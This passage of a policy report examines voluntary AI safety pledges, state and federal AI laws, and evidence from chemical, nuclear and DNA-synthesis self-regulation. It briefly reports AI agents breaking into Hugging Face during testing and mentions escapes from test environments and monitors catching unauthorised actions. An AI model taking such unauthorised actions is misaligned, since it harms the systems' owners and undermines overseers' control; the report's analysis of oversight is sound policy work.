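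Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. This is more accurate than LaCasse's description of the dates as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, because LaCasse adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The Accord does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, since two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. A company might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is now judging, or restrict the audit to a narrow part of its work and then show customers a favourable report as if it covered everything.

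Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors. The examples are still convincing, because METR's reviews of Anthropic have raised similar doubts about access and social ties. Nobody has settled whether an accounting firm with no such ties but less knowledge of AI would do better. Desai thinks AI audits need both technical evaluators' understanding of how models behave and accountants' skill in examining controls and evidence.

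The companies could easily require auditors to disclose their business relationships before starting, state what their audits left out, and have their own work reviewed. Desai also warns against making audits so expensive that small developers go without them. This warning matters more for any law that extends the duty to all developers than for the Accord, whose six signatories can all afford an auditor.

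### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December, the day after the task force set its dates, companies backed a much more general document. King Charles had met AI leaders in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that promotes transatlantic dialogue, then ran confidential talks that led to ten principles.

The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) summarises the principles as a call for AI that serves people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that people are to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions.

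It is unclear whether anyone signed the principles as executives signed the Accord. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but the foundation's announcement names companies whose staff contributed to the text and does not call them signatories. LaCasse thought it unclear how far the principles bind anyone, but the foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) concludes that the principles are voluntary and carry no penalties.

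According to Thesis9, the pledges are valuable because critics can quote them back at the companies later. George Osborne of OpenAI, for example, welcomed the pledges by saying that AI developers must ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress", and critics can repeat those words whenever OpenAI hurries a launch. But OpenAI can always reply that it was being prudent. xAI's numerical limit on lying left much less room for such a reply.

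### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

Some lawmakers have made companies' own safety frameworks enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both require leading developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it. Signing is optional, but the code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign.

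Gallagher attributes this design to politics, saying lawmakers could pass a bill only by working with what the industry already did. The design also had a practical rationale, since the companies understood their systems best and ordinary regulation could not keep up with them.

The main change is that breaking a pledge can now have legal consequences. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law as well as its own commitments, which OpenAI denied. A court can settle such a dispute over wording, which no one could do under a purely voluntary scheme, but it would probably rule long after the model's launch.

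The fines under SB 53 are small, at most $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If delaying a new model cost the company 1 per cent of its revenue during the delay, each day would cost about $1.8 million. Breaking the rule and paying a single maximum fine would then be cheaper than a one-day delay, even if the state were certain to find out. But a company may commit several violations, and a public finding that it broke the law could hurt it more than the fine by alarming customers and investors.

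Private lawsuits may cost developers more. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated a California law against unauthorised access to computers. According to Duball, they also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by pointing out that the models acted on their own. If the plaintiffs win, developers would have a strong financial reason to contain their tests, whatever they had promised. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust legal liability, together with regulation and a change in the race between companies, would reduce the risks.

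### How a duty to follow one's own rules can reward weaker rules

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules makes strict rules more expensive to have. The two companies below are invented.

| | Its published rule | What it does | Result under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | No launch until the monitor catches 95 per cent of a model's unauthorised actions | Launches when the monitor catches 90 per cent | It has broken its rule and may have to pay a fine |
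| Company B | Consider suitable monitoring before launch | Launches when the monitor catches 40 per cent | It has complied |

Company A is much safer, but it is the only one in trouble. Its lawyers will probably advise it to copy Company B's wording next time. An outside auditor would not help, because one who checks whether each company followed its own rule will criticise A and approve B.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows this pressure. The company endorsed the bill, but instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the new document as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic was therefore legally bound only by the vague promises in the framework, not by the detailed ones in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher thinks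 an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, and a more charitable explanation is possible. A company trying out an ambitious safety policy may need to keep it outside the law so that an honest failure does not become an offence. If California had forced Anthropic to submit its main policy, the company might have weakened it sooner. But this explanation also implies that the law discourages companies from making strict, enforceable promises. And keeping the main policy voluntary did not preserve it for long, since Anthropic removed the promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

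A legislature could reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements for every framework, or by making it harder for a company to weaken its framework after publishing it. Gallagher finds that current laws fall short on both, and on independent checks that companies follow their frameworks. The minimum requirements matter most, because without them the other two measures mainly punish companies that began with strict rules.

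### The case for flexible law

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has argued that SB 53 may be better because it specifies so little about what a framework must contain. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead.

Recent events partly support his view. Anthropic revised its policy three times between April and May 2026, and no legislature could have kept up. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI. A detailed statute could make developers keep paying for a test that no longer measures anything dangerous.

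The argument for flexibility is stronger for technical thresholds, which nobody yet knows how to set reliably, than for governance. Duties to employ an internal auditor, give outside evaluators access or report an escape do not go out of date when a new model appears, so keeping thresholds flexible does not justify leaving oversight flexible too.

### Standards from an outside body

Financial reporting is one model for keeping rules up to date without letting companies write them. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors use to judge companies. Gallagher accepts Ball's point that policymakers should not write technical standards, but thinks a body like this could.

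Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed another arrangement, which they call regulatory markets. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that compete to develop ways to achieve them. Competition should make those methods better and cheaper. It could also tempt a regulator to win business by being lenient, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

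*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) collects the companies' own proposals. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Rivals would have a strong incentive to find faults, but just as strong an incentive to exaggerate them and to study the model for ideas.

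A body that the industry pays for and runs might set standards that all its members already meet. Shared standards would still improve on six sets of internal ones, because outsiders could compare the companies and no company could quietly lower the standard by itself. They would also bind rivals, as the common rules in the economic models do.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Those tools include agreed measurements, a way to tell affected outsiders about a failed test, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The Accord partly imposes that duty, since the board committee is supposed to see that problems get fixed. But the committee is part of the company, and nothing prevents it from leaving a problem until after the launch.

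### Bills before Congress

Two proposals in the House of Representatives would replace some of these promises with federal requirements. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Amodei has promised evaluators similar access at Anthropic, but a company could not withdraw the access required by the act.

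The other is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, put forward as a draft in June. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the same week, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). One of its three proposals was "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. That would apply SB 53's duties nationwide and spare companies from following several versions of them. If Congress copied those laws unchanged, companies would still write the rules they have to follow, which is the main weakness of the state laws.

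In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a narrower law, which would override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards at the federal level, as Gallagher notes. Such a law would remove the only legal force that companies' frameworks have in the United States and leave the Accord in its place.

Neither House proposal had become law by early December. Duball described Congress as at an impasse at the end of September, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation. Bills that do not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will lead. Companies and others are already promoting their proposals to that Congress. Bill Gates wrote to Congress in December asking for immediate action, including a separate AI regulator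 to enforce rules on major developers. The new majority could pass such a bill more easily, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

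## How voluntary safety programmes worked in other industries

The White House Accord is two months old, so nobody can yet tell whether it has made AI safer. Chemical companies and nuclear operators have run voluntary safety programmes since the 1980s, long enough for researchers to study the results. Companies that make DNA to order have screened orders under their own pledge since 2009, but there is much less evidence about its effects.

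### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety programme that all its members had to adopt.

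The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. A company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and chose its own targets. Each year, the company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) was the first large study of the results. When it was published, the association had the power to expel companies but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

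King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. American law requires plants above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 of those chemicals by how small a spill triggers an emergency report. One pound of arsenic triggers a report, as do 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

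A large plant will usually pollute more than a small one, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each year and each branch of the industry, they therefore estimated what a plant of size s would normally emit, and measured how far the plant was from that figure:

relative emissions = actual emissions − (α + β₁s + β₂s²)

The numbers α, β₁ and β₂ come from fitting the formula to all the plants in that branch and year. A plant that emits 100 weighted units is dirty for its type if the formula predicts 80, and clean if it predicts 130.

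Firms that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than other firms of their type. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Their data therefore provide no evidence that the programme helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

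Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the same years. A member could truthfully have advertised a large cut in its emissions since joining, even though firms outside the programme were improving at least as fast. AI companies' reports of safer models have the same weakness, because there is no similar group of companies without pledges to compare them with.

### Allowing for who chose to join

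Simply comparing firms that join a programme with firms that don't can make the programme look worse than it is, if firms join because they are struggling to cut pollution, or better than it is, if they join because they were about to cut pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, a technique that relies on a factor that affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on the pollution being measured.

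An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join the programme, which covers all its plants, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. Any change at the Louisiana plant that follows from the pressure in New Jersey should then be due to membership. The researchers also used whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

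In the published study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of that decline.

The method fails if Dow learns something in New Jersey and uses it in Louisiana. The draft, which covered fewer plants, also found no significant effect on pollution per unit of output in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in some. We can therefore be more confident that the programme did not reduce pollution than that it increased it.

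Membership could increase pollution by taking pressure off a company. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this danger as moral hazard, in which a firm adopts the standard and then skimps on the work. Government inspectors may have made skimping easier. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections than other firms, and possibly more lenient ones.

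The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, which would be a reduction of about 15 per cent from the same baseline. Both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

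The difference between pollution and accidents makes economic sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. The chatbot errors that drive away a travel agency's customers differ in the same way from the rarer dangers that fall on everyone.

An accident at one firm also hurt its rivals. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this damage grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had set up Responsible Care. The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation even while failing to reduce pollution. Any pledge made to restore public trust carries this risk, since improving public opinion may be cheaper than fixing the problem.

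### What compulsory certification changed

Critics blamed the lack of outside checks. Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found that non-participants did 24 per cent better than members of self-monitored programmes, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). The chemical association had already replaced its old codes with a new management system, as its spokesman pointed out in reply to King and Lenox in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 an independent firm had to certify each member's system.

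Studies of third-party certification in voluntary programmes found no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. An earlier working paper, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, reached the same result after accounting for the fact that firms chose whether to join.

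These studies cannot rule out a small benefit, and certification may have helped some plants. The average result was probably disappointing because certifiers checked whether a company had a sound management system and followed it, but did not hold the company to a particular level of pollution. The Accord's auditors will similarly check whether a company's controls work as the company intends.

### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

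In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run or build an American nuclear power plant has belonged to it ever since.

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO worked, because it wanted the oil industry to have something similar. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, another third were on loan from operators for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on the report. On site, they checked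 equipment and watched the plant's staff handle simulated emergencies.

INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. Executives had a selfish reason to help a struggling rival, because another accident could have closed plants across the country.

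The operators' shared insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charged less for sites with good grades. A company that left INPO would have had to arrange equivalent oversight and would probably have lost its insurance. The Price-Anderson Act also makes every operator pay towards the damage from a major accident at any operator's plant, as Reddy explains in a blog post on AI insurance.

According to INPO's own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), if a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the member's chief executive, then if necessary to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it makes sure the NRC, which licenses reactors, finds out.

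The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is an example of how INPO and the NRC could work together. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. They were not satisfied with the owner's response, so they carried out more inspections and sent more letters. Their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting, INPO convened a panel that condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

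### How much credit INPO deserves

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees gave the first in-depth account of the nuclear industry's transformation after Three Mile Island and judged its self-regulation a surprising success. The Deepwater Horizon commission later reported that emergency shutdowns had fallen significantly and that radiation accident rates were a sixth of those in the 1980s. According to INPO, the typical plant could run at more than 93 per cent of its capacity in 2024.

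It is much harder to tell how much of this INPO caused. The chemical studies could compare members with non-members, but every nuclear operator joined at about the same time. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* stresses this change and the protest movements that pushed for it. Operators were also gaining experience, and they had a commercial reason to make their plants reliable, since a plant earns nothing while it is shut down.

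INPO probably contributed most in the areas that government rules reach least. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists the four themes into which Rees sorted the presidential commission's recommendations: management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. A government inspector can check a valve against a regulation but can do less about a manager who ignores warnings. Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO could change a company's management, though it needed the NRC's power to close the plant. INPO deserves some of the credit, but its share can't be measured reliably.

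INPO keeps its inspection reports private so that plant staff will speak frankly, but this secrecy can leave the public less informed. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But over two years, the NRC did not issue about 12 public safety notices, roughly 6 per cent of those it would otherwise have issued, because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

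### DNA companies that screen their orders

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send them. Laboratories use the service for vaccines, crops and basic research, but someone could also try to order genes from a dangerous virus. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members promise to compare every order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins, check the customer's identity, and have an expert examine any worrying match before deciding whether to fill the order.

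The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary pledge, but it is the industry's own estimate, and the public is fully protected only if the remaining suppliers screen too.

The computer search is cheap, and two non-profits, SecureDNA and IBBIS, offer free tools for it. Most of the cost is the time experts spend on flagged orders. A hypothetical company fills 10,000 orders a month at $200 each. Its software flags 3 per cent of them, and each flagged order takes an expert 45 minutes at $80 an hour. That costs $18,000 a month, or 0.9 per cent of revenue. If competition halves the price of DNA, the same work costs 1.8 per cent of revenue. A rival that does not screen can charge less and deliver faster, because none of its orders wait for an expert.

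Nobody can say how much harm the pledge has prevented. There is no public record of an attack using DNA bought from a supplier, but such attacks would probably be very rare even without screening. The case is therefore useful mainly as evidence about coverage and competition.

Governments have moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. American guidance from 2010 was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from suppliers that screened. This would have given those suppliers a commercial advantage, since companies that saved money by not screening would have lost a large group of customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to add ways of enforcing it, but the deadline passed without a new one. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration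 again called for enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own declarations.

Both of those measures work through federal funding and don't cover private buyers. The European Commission proposed broader legal duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, and US senators from both parties introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require suppliers to screen. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support such laws, because they would impose the same cost on rivals.

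### Four conditions and how AI compares

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. King later added, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes tend to face a threat from regulators or campaigners and have an impartial check on compliance. A fourth condition is the shared reputation that leads companies to start such programmes.

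| Condition | Chemicals before certification | Nuclear power | DNA synthesis | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Moderate, with no disaster so far | Partial, since companies also compete on safety |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Teams from other operators | Mostly companies' own declarations | Some outside reviews, by invitation |
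| Sanction | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Dearer insurance, suspension, loss of cover | Little beyond loss of membership | None in the Accord |
| Credible regulator | Limited pollution but did not enforce the programme | Could close a plant | Mostly guidance | Some powers in Europe and the states, few in Washington |

Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since nuclear power had all four at once. The chemical industry offers a partial test, because it added outside inspection in 2005 with few new penalties. Neither emissions nor accidents measurably improved, so inspection alone seems not to be enough.

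An AI company has some reason to care about its rivals' mistakes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the White House asked all the leading developers, not only OpenAI, for new promises. But an AI company can also win customers when a rival has an accident. When American nuclear operators founded INPO, they mostly sold electricity in separate areas under government price controls, so they did not lose sales by helping a weak plant. AI companies compete directly for the same customers, and the race models suggest they would find it much harder to help one another.

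Competition also makes peer inspection harder. An engineer from one utility can spend two weeks in another's plant without learning much that threatens the host's business, but an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to build its next model. The head of the federal agency that regulates offshore drilling raised a similar worry about copying INPO in the oil industry. Independent evaluators avoid this problem but have less experience of running such systems. The speed of AI development is another obstacle. Reactors of a few known designs stay in the same place for decades, while an AI company could release several generations of models between two INPO-style inspections.

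Inspectors also need something to measure. Nuclear plants count emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, and the chemical studies were possible only because the law made companies report their emissions. AI has no similar record. If AI companies were required to report every escape from a test environment, every serious misuse and every breach of a safety framework, researchers could find out in a few years whether pledges work, even if the pledges stayed voluntary.

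The Frontier Model Forum, which already coordinates work on risk among all the major American AI developers except xAI, could grow into something like INPO. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines aviation and nuclear power and concludes that industry-led initiatives can make good use of AI companies' expertise. According to Lawfare, the Forum lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight. It also has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer, which could make a bad grade expensive, and competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another. The small number of leading companies does help, because each can see what the others do and has a large stake in the result.

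Even a well-designed programme can fail without a regulator. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. In 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman called the scheme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

The US government can put pressure on AI companies, but only unpredictably. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fears about hacking forced the administration to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The NRC's power helped INPO because operators knew in advance that the NRC could close a dangerous plant. An AI company that cannot predict what will make the government intervene has less reason to adopt any particular safeguard. Closing a plant also stopped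 the danger, whereas no regulator can withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

The nuclear comparison also fails because that industry's safety improved while it was hardly growing, which makes AI companies unlikely to copy it willingly. Three Mile Island kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. Aviation shows that growth and safety can go together. Between 1955 and 1991 the number of flights rose at least tenfold, while major accidents fell from about 14 a year to four or five. But airlines had a federal regulator throughout, and they could learn from each crash because no single one threatened everyone.

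The DNA framework's use of government money may be the easiest idea to apply to AI. Federal agencies already buy AI, and they could limit their purchases to companies that pass an independent inspection, without waiting for Congress to create a licensing system. Companies that didn't pass would lose government sales, a real penalty but a small one for those that sell mainly to the public. The rule would have little effect on a foreign developer that gives its model weights away and never sells to the American government.
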